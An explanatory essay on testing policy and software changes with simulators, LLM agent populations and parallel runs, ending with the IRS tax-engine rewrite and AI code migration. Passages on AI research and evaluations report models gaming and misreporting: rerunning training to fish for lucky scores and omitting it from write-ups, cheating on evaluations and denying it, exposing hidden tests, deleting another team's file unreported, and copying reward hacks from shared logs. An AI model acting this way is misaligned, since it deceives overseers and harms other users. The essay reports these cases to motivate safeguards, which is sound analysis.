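Even after a legislature enacts a policy, part of its effect cannot be observed. The Affordable Care Act prompted some people who were already eligible for Medicaid to enroll. The Congressional Budget Office could not count them, because no record shows who would have enrolled without the law.

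National accounts can't show whether a single rule change had its predicted effect. In March 2024, the Office for Budget Responsibility forecast that the UK government would borrow £87 billion in the coming financial year. It borrowed £152 billion, largely because of persistent inflation, high interest rates and new spending decisions. An error of that size would hide a £500 million shortfall in the savings promised from a benefit reform.

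Given this record, a single figure for a policy's effect is not enough. The National Research Council's *Improving Information for Social Policy Decisions* (1991) opens its chapter on validation by criticizing policy models for coming with "no confidence or error band". A reviewer can send back any proposal, from a person or an AI, that estimates a saving of, say, €50,000 without giving a range and the assumptions behind it.

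### Populations made of language models

Some researchers hope to predict how people will react to a policy by simulating them. They give a language model a persona (a written description of someone's age, work and attitudes), a memory of earlier events and a list of permitted actions. The software creates hundreds or thousands of these simulated people, called agents, and sets rules for who can see or talk to whom. In each round, it prompts the model to choose each agent's next action, then updates the agents' surroundings. The researchers then compare runs with and without the policy.

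*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) built such a population to test the rules of social media platforms, such as which posts to recommend. Each persona was based on a real user's posts. The researchers trained a small language model first to reproduce real users' reactions to events, and then to prefer those reactions to false ones that an untrained model had produced. The trained agents chose the same type of action as the real user 65.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the untrained model and 36.1% for random choice.

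A learning algorithm then searched for better platform rules inside the simulation. Its recommendations raised the share of interactions between users with opposing views from 4% to 56%, while a measure of toxic language fell by about 30%. Limiting whose posts could spread reduced the reach of a false claim from 40% to 24%.

These results show that the algorithm can steer the simulated users, but not that it could steer real ones. There is little evidence that the simulated population as a whole behaves realistically. When Huang and colleagues gave the agents news about US abortion law from 2022, average opinion fell and then gradually recovered. They considered this realistic because it followed the expected course of public opinion, but a comparison with polls would have been a stronger test.

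*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a simulation that the researchers spent 16 months developing with a university's emergency team. The first version had 100 agents spreading rumours during a lockdown. The team doubted its value because they could not compare it with real conversations, many of which take place in private channels. The researchers switched to simulating a stadium evacuation during the annual graduation ceremony, which the team could watch.

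Errors in the early versions prompted the officials to share what they knew. When they saw every agent moving at the same speed, they asked about people with disabilities. They also pointed out that graduates would look for their families. At the real ceremony in May 2025, relatives and friends made up more than half of the crowd, and the worst congestion formed where graduates went to meet them. The final version had about 13,000 agents. A language model made their decisions and wrote their messages, while ordinary software handled their movement.

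In a simulated storm, opening one extra exit cut the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%. Moving the volunteer coordinators, one of the officials' first ideas, made little difference. The university began reviewing whether the extra exit was feasible. It also adopted two other proposals from the project, which changed how coordinators guide people and set different procedures for different emergencies.

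The officials trusted the simulation largely because its routine exit took about 20 minutes, as the real one did. But the researchers had built the final version after watching the ceremony, so the match was not a prediction. No real emergency has tested the new procedures.

### Objections to simulated populations

A country usually changes a given law only once. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that the usual test of a predictive model, comparing its predictions with outcomes, doesn't work for such a change. If a simulation predicts that a proposed law would do harm and the government drops it, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right. If the government adopts the law, it learns what happened under that law, but not what would have happened under the alternatives.

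This problem affects every policy model, but researchers can at least test a conventional microsimulation on an old law, using only data from before it took effect. That test is less reliable for a language model. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, warn that past events may be in the model's training data and that it can sometimes recognise them even after researchers remove the identifying details. Simulated agents that appear to predict enrolment under the Affordable Care Act might be reproducing figures from the model's training data.

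The results can also depend on details that should not matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Every persona described a strategic player who wanted the highest score. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was written as a bulleted list than when it was written in plain prose. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2.

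Other choices, such as how the software presented the history of the game, had little effect, and it would be hard to guess beforehand which ones matter. These are no longer the newest models, and the game is very different from a benefit claim. But if formatting caused 76 more or fewer households out of 100 to trim their earnings, the estimated saving would change by €38,000. Ye and colleagues want researchers to vary the format, wording and model before they draw conclusions, with the strictest tests for claims about policy.

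Another problem, raised by Wu and colleagues, is that agents with different personas still behave too much alike. In a number-guessing game, GPT-4 chose the same popular numbers as people, but it chose the less popular ones much less often than people did. Fewer than half of the 21 recent simulation studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed had explicitly measured how much the agents' behaviour varied, and most of those that did found less variety than among people. In the benefit example, 60 households trim their earnings and 40 do not. If every agent made the majority's choice, the estimated saving would be zero.

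Many simulations also lack the things that laws change. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) points out that policies often work through incentives, default options or the chance of an audit. If the agents only exchange messages, the researcher has to describe the new policy in the prompt. An agent that reads about a €500 loss doesn't then have less money for rent, so the results only show how the model reacts to the description.

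Luo and colleagues add three conditions for using these simulations in government. Officials should not treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical finding, the people it represents should help to design and check it, and an identifiable person should be accountable for each choice in it. They also want someone other than the body that commissions a simulation to validate it. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that proposes a rule should not also create the simulated population used to test it.

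### Exploring what might happen

Many supporters of agent populations accept that these simulations cannot yet predict the effect of a policy, and value them for exploring possibilities. Wu and colleagues think the simulations can suggest explanations for social patterns, which researchers can then investigate by other means. The emergency team used its simulation in a similar way. After seeing the benefit of one extra exit, an official suggested another behind the stage, and the team dropped the idea when it worked less well in a further run.

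An official vetting the €18,000 limit could ask a thousand agents how they would stay eligible. One agent might suggest asking an employer to delay a bonus until the next tax year, which a model of working hours would miss. The official could then check past pay records to see whether people do this. The agents are a poor guide to how many people would use the loophole, but one realistic example is enough to justify a closer look.

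Failing to find a loophole is much weaker evidence that none exists, particularly if the agents all think alike. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, reviewed 74 studies and considered exploratory use defensible if the patterns hold up under changes in random seed, wording and model, and if evidence could in principle prove them wrong. They found no methodological support for using unconstrained language models to estimate a policy's precise impact. An exploratory figure could still end up in an official document and, as Luo and colleagues warn, later become the baseline for other models.

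### Which legal changes simulation can vet

Simulation works best on changes to rates, thresholds and formulas when people have little reason or opportunity to change their behaviour in response, such as a small annual increase in a flat-rate benefit. Microsimulation can show who gains, what the change costs and whether it affects another benefit, provided the survey it draws on includes enough of the people affected. Translating the text of the rules into code can also reveal gaps and contradictions in them. A reviewer can check the results of both methods household by household.

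When people do have a reason to respond, simulation can still give a useful range if they have faced similar choices before. The reviewer should then ask whether the change would be worth making at the bad end of the range. A government that would accept the lower earnings limit for a saving of €15,200 does not need to know exactly how many households will reduce their earnings. If it needs €40,000 to justify the harm to claimants, it should not go ahead on the basis of the static estimate.

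For a policy with no close precedent, such as a universal basic income, these methods can estimate only the immediate cost and distribution. Better evidence would have to come from a pilot scheme. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, could limit the damage from a mistake.

Simulation is also a poor way to vet the removal of protective rules, which matters because officials now use AI to identify regulations to delete. A household survey doesn't record the fires that a building regulation prevented. A model could easily add up what builders would save without the regulation, but it could estimate the number of resulting fires only with evidence from places or periods without the rule.

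## Why the proposal that scores best in a simulator is overrated

If an agent tries many versions of a change in a simulator and submits the top scorer, part of that version's score is probably due to an error in its favour. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who take estimates at face value and pick the highest should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero.

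### The arithmetic of picking a winner

Suppose an agent drafts 100 versions of a benefit reform, each of which would actually save €10 million a year. A microsimulation scores them with unbiased errors that have a standard deviation of €2 million, so about two thirds of the scores fall between €8 million and €12 million, and which version scores highest is purely a matter of luck.

If the errors follow a bell curve, about 1% of them are more than 2.3 standard deviations above zero, so roughly one score in 100 should be that far above the truth. The top score is sometimes much further off, so on average it is 2.5 standard deviations too high. If the government chooses the proposal with that score, it gets €10 million instead of the promised €15 million.

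| Versions tried | Average overrating of the top scorer | Predicted saving | Real saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | €10 million | €10 million |
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations | €13 million | €10 million |
| 100 | 2.5 standard deviations | €15 million | €10 million |
| 10,000 | 3.9 standard deviations | €18 million | €10 million |

A pass mark gives little protection when many versions are tested. If the government adopts only reforms with a predicted saving of at least €14 million, a single version has about a 2% chance of passing by luck, but the best of 100 has about a 90% chance.

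These figures assume that the versions' errors are independent. If the survey behind the model misses some claimants, every version's predicted saving falls by about the same amount, so none gains an advantage over the others. Close variants of one rule share most of their errors, so the agent's choice of the highest-scoring one inflates the predicted saving less.

The overrating also shrinks when some proposals really are better than others. Smith and Winkler calculated this for three options. When all three are equally good, the winner is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the figure is 0.54, and the best option wins 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader noticed a mistake in their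 simulation.

The top-scoring proposal may still be the best choice available. If the simulator is equally accurate for every proposal, no other proposal has a better expected result. The inflated score causes harm when someone compares it with the cost of the change, a safety limit, or the value of leaving the system alone.

### What a wide search adds

An agent can try thousands of versions where an engineer would try a handful, but where it searches matters more than how many versions it tries. In the table, going from 100 versions to 10,000 adds just 1.4 standard deviations. Engineers check a simulator against familiar conditions, and its errors are likely to be larger when the search moves outside those conditions.

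Suppose the agent tries 50 familiar versions of the reform, for which the simulator's typical error is €2 million, and 50 unusual ones, for which it is €6 million. Every version would actually save €10 million. On average, the highest score is about €14.5 million among the familiar versions and about €23.5 million among the unusual ones. The agent will therefore usually submit an unusual version, which is the kind the simulator judges least accurately.

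A wide search can also exploit a specific flaw in the simulator. For example, a static microsimulation could make a benefit with a very sharp income cut-off appear to save a lot of money, because it doesn't model people reducing their earnings to stay eligible. Every version with a sharp cut-off would score well. The agent doesn't have to understand the flaw or intend to cheat, since a search that keeps whatever scores best will tend to select proposals that benefit from the flaw.

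Luck and exploitation call for different checks. If a version won because it happened to suit the households in one survey, its advantage should mostly disappear when analysts rerun it on a fresh sample. An advantage that comes from a flaw in the simulator will remain however many times they rerun it, and it can be far larger than the simulator's usual errors.

Agents sometimes produce the lucky results themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

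Both models repeated almost identical training runs, which let random variation improve their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training). Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that did little. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a reader of the write-ups would not have known how many tries it took to get the scores, and so could not have discounted them properly.

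### A grid controller that kept lines switched off

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a simulator flaw that raises a score. The paper describes a controller built for AI4RealNet, a contest to run a simulated transmission grid of 118 junctions for a week at a time. A simulated attacker cuts lines in three regions, choosing from a fixed list of six or ten lines in each. The contest's rules cancel an attack if any line on that region's list is already out of service.

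The controller therefore kept one listed line in each region switched off unless the grid was too heavily loaded. The team ran the controller on 764 scenarios, with and without this tactic.

| Controller | Scenarios completed | Attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| With the tactic | 706 | 62 |
| Without it | 679 | 2,378 |

A real attacker would pick another line, and the grid would have less spare capacity because the controller had already removed a line. The tactic could therefore raise the score while making a real grid easier to bring down.

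The researchers designed the tactic by hand, explained why it worked and measured its effect. An agent that found the same tactic by trial and error might report only the 706 completed scenarios. The rise in completions is small enough to look like ordinary good engineering, but the 97% fall in attacks should make a reviewer suspicious, because switching off three lines would not normally deter an attacker.

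Luck also misled the same project. On ten scenarios, a different choice of lines to switch off beat the original by 16.5 points and passed the team's significance test. When the controller used it on the contest's 208 validation scenarios, the score rose by only 0.78 points, which is within the noise. In the retest for the final round, it scored 4.2 points below the original. The cause was too few scenarios rather than a wide search, since there was only one alternative.

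### How often models cheat

Deliberate exploitation is common enough to plan for. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The institute tested five leading models on cyber-security tasks, and all five cheated, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). Most would not admit it when asked. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

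Cheating rates vary widely between models, though. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results, including 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

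Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tampering with the scorer. In one case, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The estimates are also rough, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

Choosing a model with a low rate of cheating helps, but picking the best of many runs reduces that benefit. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, independently each time, there is a 55% chance that at least one of 100 runs contains a cheat. At 4.1%, the chance is 98%. A cheat that fools the simulator is likely to score well, so picking the top scorer tends to select the cheat. The true chance for a given simulator could be much higher or lower, because a model may cheat often on one kind of task and hardly ever on another.

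### When the evaluator is too optimistic

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) simulated what happens when a gate relies on scores that are too high. In each of 3,000 simulated campaigns, an agent proposed ten updates to its own instructions, memory or tools. Each update was equally likely to be helpful, with a true gain of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or harmful, with a true loss of 0.10.

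A naive gate accepted an update if the evaluator's scores showed a gain of at least 0.05 with statistical confidence. A calibrated gate also compared the evaluator with a trusted reference procedure on a separate sample, then subtracted a cautious estimate of how much the evaluator overrated updates. The table shows the number of campaigns in which each gate accepted at least one harmful update.

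| Evaluator's optimism | Apparent effect of a harmful update | Naive gate | Calibrated gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 0.25 | +0.15 | 2,997 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

The naive gate fails abruptly once the optimism is large enough to lift a harmful update over the 0.05 threshold. The three campaigns it got through safely were probably those where all ten updates happened to be helpful, which should occur about three times in 3,000. Its results were identical with 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 observations per test, because a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the optimism.

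Lonkar chose the size of the optimistic bias and used no real agent, so the table can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. It does show that an ordinary confidence interval doesn't protect against a biased evaluator.

Calibration requires enough data, and the data must be representative. With 5,000 observations, the calibrated gate accepted only 53% to 76% of the helpful updates, while with 20,000 it accepted them all. When Lonkar calibrated on unrepresentative data, where the optimism was 0.05 instead of the actual 0.25, the gate accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns. This is a serious problem for legal changes, because analysts can calibrate a policy model only on past reforms, and a new reform may be unlike any of them.

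### Remedies and their limits

The standard correction for luck is to shrink each score towards the average of all proposals:

adjusted score = average + (score − average) × t² ÷ (t² + s²)

Here t is the standard deviation of the proposals' true values and s is that of the simulator's errors. If true savings average €10 million, t is €1 million and s is €2 million, the multiplier is 1/5, and a score of €15 million becomes an estimate of €11 million. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) notes in *The optimizer's curse* that Smith and Winkler used a fuller version of this method, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

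Shrinking can also change the ranking. Suppose a familiar proposal scores €14 million with a typical error of €1 million, and an unusual one scores €16 million with a typical error of €3 million. Shrinking lowers the scores to €12 million and €10.6 million respectively, which puts the familiar proposal ahead.

The multiplier s is hard to estimate because analysts need past predictions to compare with outcomes, and systems that nobody can test rarely supply many. Shrinking the scores also doesn't solve the problem of a proposal that exploits a flaw in the model. If a loophole gives a proposal a score of €60 million, a multiplier of 1/5 still leaves it with €12 million, and it still ranks first.

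Another remedy is to score the winner on a second simulator that the proposer has never seen. If the two simulators' errors are independent, the €15 million winner will score €10 million on average in the second one. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will keep half of the €5 million it gained by luck and score €12.5 million on average. Two network twins built from the same faulty equipment records could produce almost identical scores and both be wrong.

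The second simulator also has to stay hidden from the agent. If the agent learns that simulator's results and keeps revising until a version passes, it is searching for errors in both simulators at once. Under Lonkar's rule, an audit result used to modify a proposal is not fresh evidence for the modified version, which needs a new sample.

A cap on the number of tries is simpler to enforce, as long as the agent can't practise on its own copy of the simulator. But cutting the number of tries from 10,000 to 100 only reduces the overrating from 3.9 to 2.5 standard deviations, and it may stop the agent from finding a better proposal. A cap also doesn't prevent an agent that already knows of a flaw in the simulator from exploiting it on the first try.

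If the number of proposals isn't capped, the standard of proof should rise with each one, because each is another chance to pass by luck. In an example with three tests per update, Lonkar's deliberately conservative formula requires about 85,000 observations per test for the first update, 158,000 for the tenth and 232,000 for the hundredth.

Recording every rejected proposal makes the other remedies easier to apply. A reviewer who knows that the winner was picked from 3,000 attempts can discount its score more than if it had been picked from three. The simulator's own software should keep the log, because the Epoch AI write-ups show that a proposer may omit its reruns. If many rejected proposals rely on the same odd feature, the log can also point engineers to a flaw worth fixing.

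Agents should not be able to read that log, however. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, built on six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. Hiding the log does, however, prevent an honest agent from using it to learn why its earlier proposals failed.

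## Running rewritten software beside the system it replaces

An agency replacing an old program has an advantage over a grid operator or a legislature because the old program still runs. Engineers can compare its answers with the new program's on real cases instead of relying on a simulator. This comparison, called a parallel run, suits programs that will do the same thing after the rewrite, such as the routine that computes interest on late tax payments.

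### The procedure

Engineers start by sending every real input, here the details of each late payment, to both programs. The old program goes on producing bills. The new one must not affect anyone yet, so the engineers replace its connections to the printers, the bank and the live account records with stand-ins that record whatever the program sends them. If the new program needs a reply from outside, such as the bank's confirmation of a payment, the stand-in returns the reply that the old program received.

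A comparison program then lines up the two sets of outputs and lists the differences. For the interest routine, the results might include these accounts:

| Account | Old program | New program | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $41.18 | $41.18 | No difference |
| B | $17.02 | $17.03 | The new program rounds fractions of a cent, and the old one drops them |
| C | $0.00 | $88.40 | The translation lost an exemption for soldiers in combat zones |
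| D | $74.00 | $72.00 | The old program counts 29 February twice |

The engineers have to find the cause of each difference and decide what to do about it. The difference in account C needs a repair, the one in account D comes from a mistake in the old program, and the one in account B could be treated either way. After each round of repairs, they run both programs again, until no unexplained differences remain. Then they cut over, meaning the new program's output becomes the one that counts. They usually keep the old program ready as a fallback for a while.

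Sorting the differences takes the most work. Americans file about 150 million individual tax returns a year, so if the programs disagree on one return in 1,000, the engineers face 150,000 differences. Most will share a few causes, so the engineers can group them by pattern and examine a handful from each group. That sample could miss a second fault in the group. For example, most of the one-cent differences might come from rounding, and a few from a wrong interest rate on very small debts.

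Programs that maintain running balances are harder to compare. If the new program gets a balance wrong in March, its interest for April will be wrong too, and a single fault will show up as a mismatch every month. Engineers can avoid this by resetting the new program's balances to the old program's after each cycle, but then they will miss errors that are invisible in one month and add up over a year. Running the comparison both with and without resets is safer, but takes more computing time.

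### How much a clean run proves

Suppose the new program gets a fraction p of all cases wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen cases all match is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the new software matches the old system on n representative cases, one can be 95% confident that the true mismatch rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were 3/n, the chance of seeing no mismatches in n cases would be about 5%, and at higher rates it would be even smaller.

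Ten million clean cases bound the error rate at 3 in 10 million, which still allows about 45 wrong returns out of 150 million. To lower the bound to one wrong return a year, the engineers would need 450 million clean cases, or three years' worth of returns.

The 45 errors could also all fall on the same kind of taxpayer. If one return in 100,000, or 1,500 a year, involves some unusual exemption, a random sample of 10 million returns contains only about 100 of them. If all 100 match, the rule of three bounds the error rate within this group at 3%, which is again 45 returns. Engineers can get a much lower bound by seeking out the rare cases. If they run all 1,500 such returns from the previous year and find no mismatch, the bound falls to 0.2%, or three returns.

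The rule fails if the test cases differ from the cases to come. Ten million returns from July and August are poor evidence of how the program will do in the weeks before the April deadline, when the volume is much higher and the mix of returns is different. Strictly speaking, a repair also restarts the count, because the earlier cases ran on a different program. Engineers can rerun those cases to check that the repair hasn't broken anything, but cases they used to find and fix faults are no longer a fair test of how the program will do on new ones.

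### The IRS's new tax engine

The IRS has tried to replace software this way on a very large scale. It keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, a 1960s system written in assembly code. In April 2016, the agency set out to rewrite the system's two most complex programs in Java. These programs post transactions to the accounts, settle the accounts and analyse them. The IRS calls their replacement the Individual Tax Processing Engine. According to Federal News Network, the job involved about 200,000 lines of code, and the IRS patented a conversion method devised by one of its former managers.

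*The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, describes a standard of success based entirely on whether the new engine's outputs matched those of the old programs. To check this, the IRS invented a form of testing that ran large volumes of tax data through both versions and compared the results. The tests also measured speed. The engine initially took 4.6 hours for a job with a three-hour limit, and it met the limit after engineers doubled its share of the mainframe.

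The project sorted the defects it found into three classes. Some were coding errors in the Java. Others were errors of logic or data in the old system, including inconsistent formats that did no harm in daily use but prevented a match. The rest were "acceptable differences", which the IRS decided to leave alone after testing the systems that receive the engine's output. If those tests showed any sign of harm, the IRS did not accept the difference. This rule is sensible, but its reliability depends on the quality of the tests.

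After this testing, the IRS planned to run the new engine beside the live system from April to December 2024, a stage it called parallel operations, and then switch to the new engine in January 2025. To enter this stage, the engine had to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect. A cycle is one week of tax processing, and the IRS had picked weeks from different parts of the year, including peak season, the end of the year, and the period when complicated late returns arrive.

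In September 2023, the project reported that it would miss this target. Two months later, the chief information officer verbally approved a new plan to test all the chosen cycles, fix as many defects as possible and start parallel operations in April anyway. To keep to its schedule, the agency dropped the requirement for 38 clean cycles before parallel operations could start.

The project's own briefing listed seven concerns about this decision. The team would have to prove that the engine was ready while still repairing it. Serious defects might surface too late to leave a meaningful period of stable running before January. Parallel operations would miss the peak of the filing season, which runs from January to mid-April, so the engine would first handle peak demand after going live. The team would not fully test the year-end cycles before the switch, and expected that it might have to repair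 the resulting defects in mid-2025.

Even 38 clean weekly cycles would have been modest evidence. If the IRS had drawn the weeks at random, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the share of faulty weeks at about 8%, or four weeks a year. Choosing the weeks to cover every season was better than drawing them at random, but the agency then dropped the part of the requirement that made the start date depend on the results.

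In December 2023, the IRS also closed the entry for this risk in its tracking system, and the risk disappeared from the quarterly report to Congress. TIGTA found that the IRS should have kept the entry open because the defects remained and the new approach was itself a way of coping with the risk. The agency had added a new entry by June 2024.

The IRS did start parallel operations in April 2024. Later that year, its commissioner, Danny Werfel, postponed the switch until after the 2025 filing season, with a new goal of summer 2025, as GovExec's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024) reports. One reason was that the parallel run had not included a peak season, and the delay gave the engineers time to run both systems through a full filing season. Werfel also feared that a failed launch would pull staff away from the agency's other modernization projects. The delay could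 cost up to $70 million, which is less than 50 cents for each return filed in a year.

In The Tax Adviser's *IRS IT overhaul set to finish by 2028, former official says*, the former Treasury official Faulkender argues that the IRS doesn't need to update code that works, because AI can program in the old languages even if few people still can. On this view, modernization should concentrate on getting the agency's systems to exchange information. The argument weakens one reason for converting code, the shortage of programmers. But someone still has to check the changes an AI makes to the assembly code, and the IRS lost 2,163 of its IT staff, a quarter of the unit, in the 2025 job cuts. The people who know the old system best are also the ones who can tell an acceptable difference from a fault.

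### How well AI converts old code

Mistral converted the energy operator's 40,000 lines of Fortran, which simulate an underground reservoir, to the more modern language C++. Before agents translated any code, Mistral built a way to compare the two versions. Agents added instructions to the Fortran program to save its internal values at certain points, and a test program loaded the same values into the C++ version and checked that its results agreed numerically. The client's engineers chose the intermediate points that mattered most.

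Checking intermediate values is stricter than comparing final results, because two errors can cancel out by the end of a calculation. It also helps reviewers locate a fault. They can't simply read the two versions side by side, because good C++ is structured differently from old Fortran.

Mistral found a good way of using the agents on its third attempt. In the first, each agent independently translated one subroutine. After a week the company had a program that worked but was still structured like the Fortran original, with the same tangled jumps and global variables, which any part of the code can alter. The second attempt used a team of agents, with a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer for each module. The code was much better, but the agents got stuck on bugs with nobody there to help. In the third, a person guided the coder, tester and reviewer through the program one module at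 a time.

The first attempt shows what a parallel run can miss, since the output was functional but the code was hard to maintain. An agency that judges a conversion only by its output could pay for a program that its staff understand no better than the old one.

Mistral's account covers one project and comes from the company that did the work. Benchmarks allow a broader comparison. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* (October 2026) presents the COBOL test that the company's newest models mostly pass, in which a model has to translate an existing program into another language and preserve its behaviour.

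*Code Migration*, by the AI-testing company Vals AI, reports weaker results. A model without internet access receives a working program and rewrites it in another language. The testers run the new version on tests the model has never seen. Thirty of the programs are in modern languages, with four translations of each, and ten are in COBOL. At the end of October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led, passing 69.8% of the tests, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 68.2% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.7%.

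The COBOL programs count for a quarter of the overall score, so a reader can work out the models' COBOL scores. Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 both passed about 70% of the COBOL tests, although Haiku is a much weaker model that passed only 36% of the tests on modern languages. No model did noticeably better. The most likely explanation is that every model scores zero on three of the ten programs, perhaps because of faults in the tests. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark with one that uses revised tests. The 70% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the best models translate COBOL.

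The results for modern languages are more informative, and they show that a high average score does not mean the programs are usable. GPT-6 Astra passed at least half of the tests on 89 of the 120 translations but did not pass every test on any of them. Claude Fable 5 had a lower average but fully reproduced six. A tax agency needs the whole program to work, so the number of full reproductions matters more to it than the number of translations that pass at least half of the tests.

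In April 2026, the best agent on Factory's benchmark of old programming languages passed 42.5% of the tasks. Models have improved since then, but the failures are still instructive because most of those Factory describes were close to the right answer and looked plausible. A program that compares every case with the old system's output will find errors like these, which reviewers will miss if they only glance at a few results.

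The usefulness of a parallel run also depends on the kind of program. Batch programs, such as an overnight interest calculation, read one file and write another, so engineers can easily run the old and new versions on the same input. Cognition (2026), an AI coding company, estimates that batch programs make up 30% to 50% of COBOL migrations. Its agents can rewrite such a program and keep revising it until its output matches the original's.

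Transactional programs respond to people in real time, as when a clerk changes an address while a payment arrives. Their answers depend on a database built up over decades and on the exact order of events. If the new program handles two requests in the opposite order, it may give a different answer without being wrong. As of April 2026, Cognition, which sells agents, considered agents unable to migrate these systems on their own because there are no clean pairs of inputs and outputs to test against. These systems make up at least half of the market.

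### Faults that matching outputs can miss

Some code runs only once a year, or less often. A tax system has special steps for closing the year, for leap days, and for deadlines that the government extends after a disaster. A parallel run that starts in April and ends in December never reaches the year-end steps, even if it covers millions of cases. An AI can convert the code in weeks, but testing these steps in a parallel run still means waiting until they occur.

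Engineers can partly get round this by replaying old inputs. An agency that has kept last year's data can run it all through both programs in a few days. For events that the records don't contain, engineers can invent inputs, set both programs' clocks to the right date and check the new program's output against the old one's.

Smith names arithmetic precision among the real tests of a COBOL migration. COBOL programs normally store money as exact decimal numbers with a fixed number of digits. A careless programmer may use a standard binary format in Java, which can't hold most decimal fractions exactly. For example, $1.005 should round up to $1.01, but the binary format stores it as slightly less than 1.005, so it rounds down to $1.00. COBOL also drops extra digits unless the programmer specifies rounding. Java has an exact decimal type, but a translation that uses it still has to match the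 old program's choice to round or drop digits at every step.

A parallel run catches such faults easily because they affect so many accounts. But engineers faced with a million one-cent differences may set the comparison program to ignore anything up to a cent. That also hides any real fault whose effect is small on the day of the test, such as an error in a daily rate, which adds up the longer a debt lasts. It is better to make the new program drop the fractions as the old one does, which removes the differences and allows the tolerance to return to zero.

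Other systems may depend on features of the output that the comparison ignores. Suppose the old program writes an amount as 00042.50 and the new one writes 42.50. A numeric comparison will find a match, but a program that reads eight characters from a fixed position will fail. The order of the records and the file's arrival time can matter too. Engineers can guard against this by comparing the files character by character or feeding the new output to copies of the receiving programs, as the IRS did with its acceptable differences.

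The old program's mistakes are the most awkward case because a parallel run treats them as correct. In the table of accounts, the old program overcharges account D by $2. If the engineers fix this during the conversion, every account with a debt running over 29 February will mismatch, and they could easily miss a new fault among the expected differences. It is cleaner to copy the mistake into the new program, record it, and correct it separately after the switch. Taxpayers will keep overpaying until then, so an agency that finds a serious error should correct the old program at once and continue the comparison with the corrected version.

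An AI translator makes this harder to manage because it may tidy up an odd-looking line without reporting the change. If the line was a mistake, the engineers will see a mismatch and learn about it, but if it was an exemption that applies to a dozen people a year, they will see a mismatch only if one of those people is in the test data.

### When one AI writes the code and the tests

Teams without tests for an old program often ask the AI rewriting it to write some. If the AI has misunderstood the combat-zone exemption, it will probably leave the exemption out of the code and then write a test that passes only if soldiers are charged interest. The code will pass because the test contains the same mistake, which makes this another common-cause failure.

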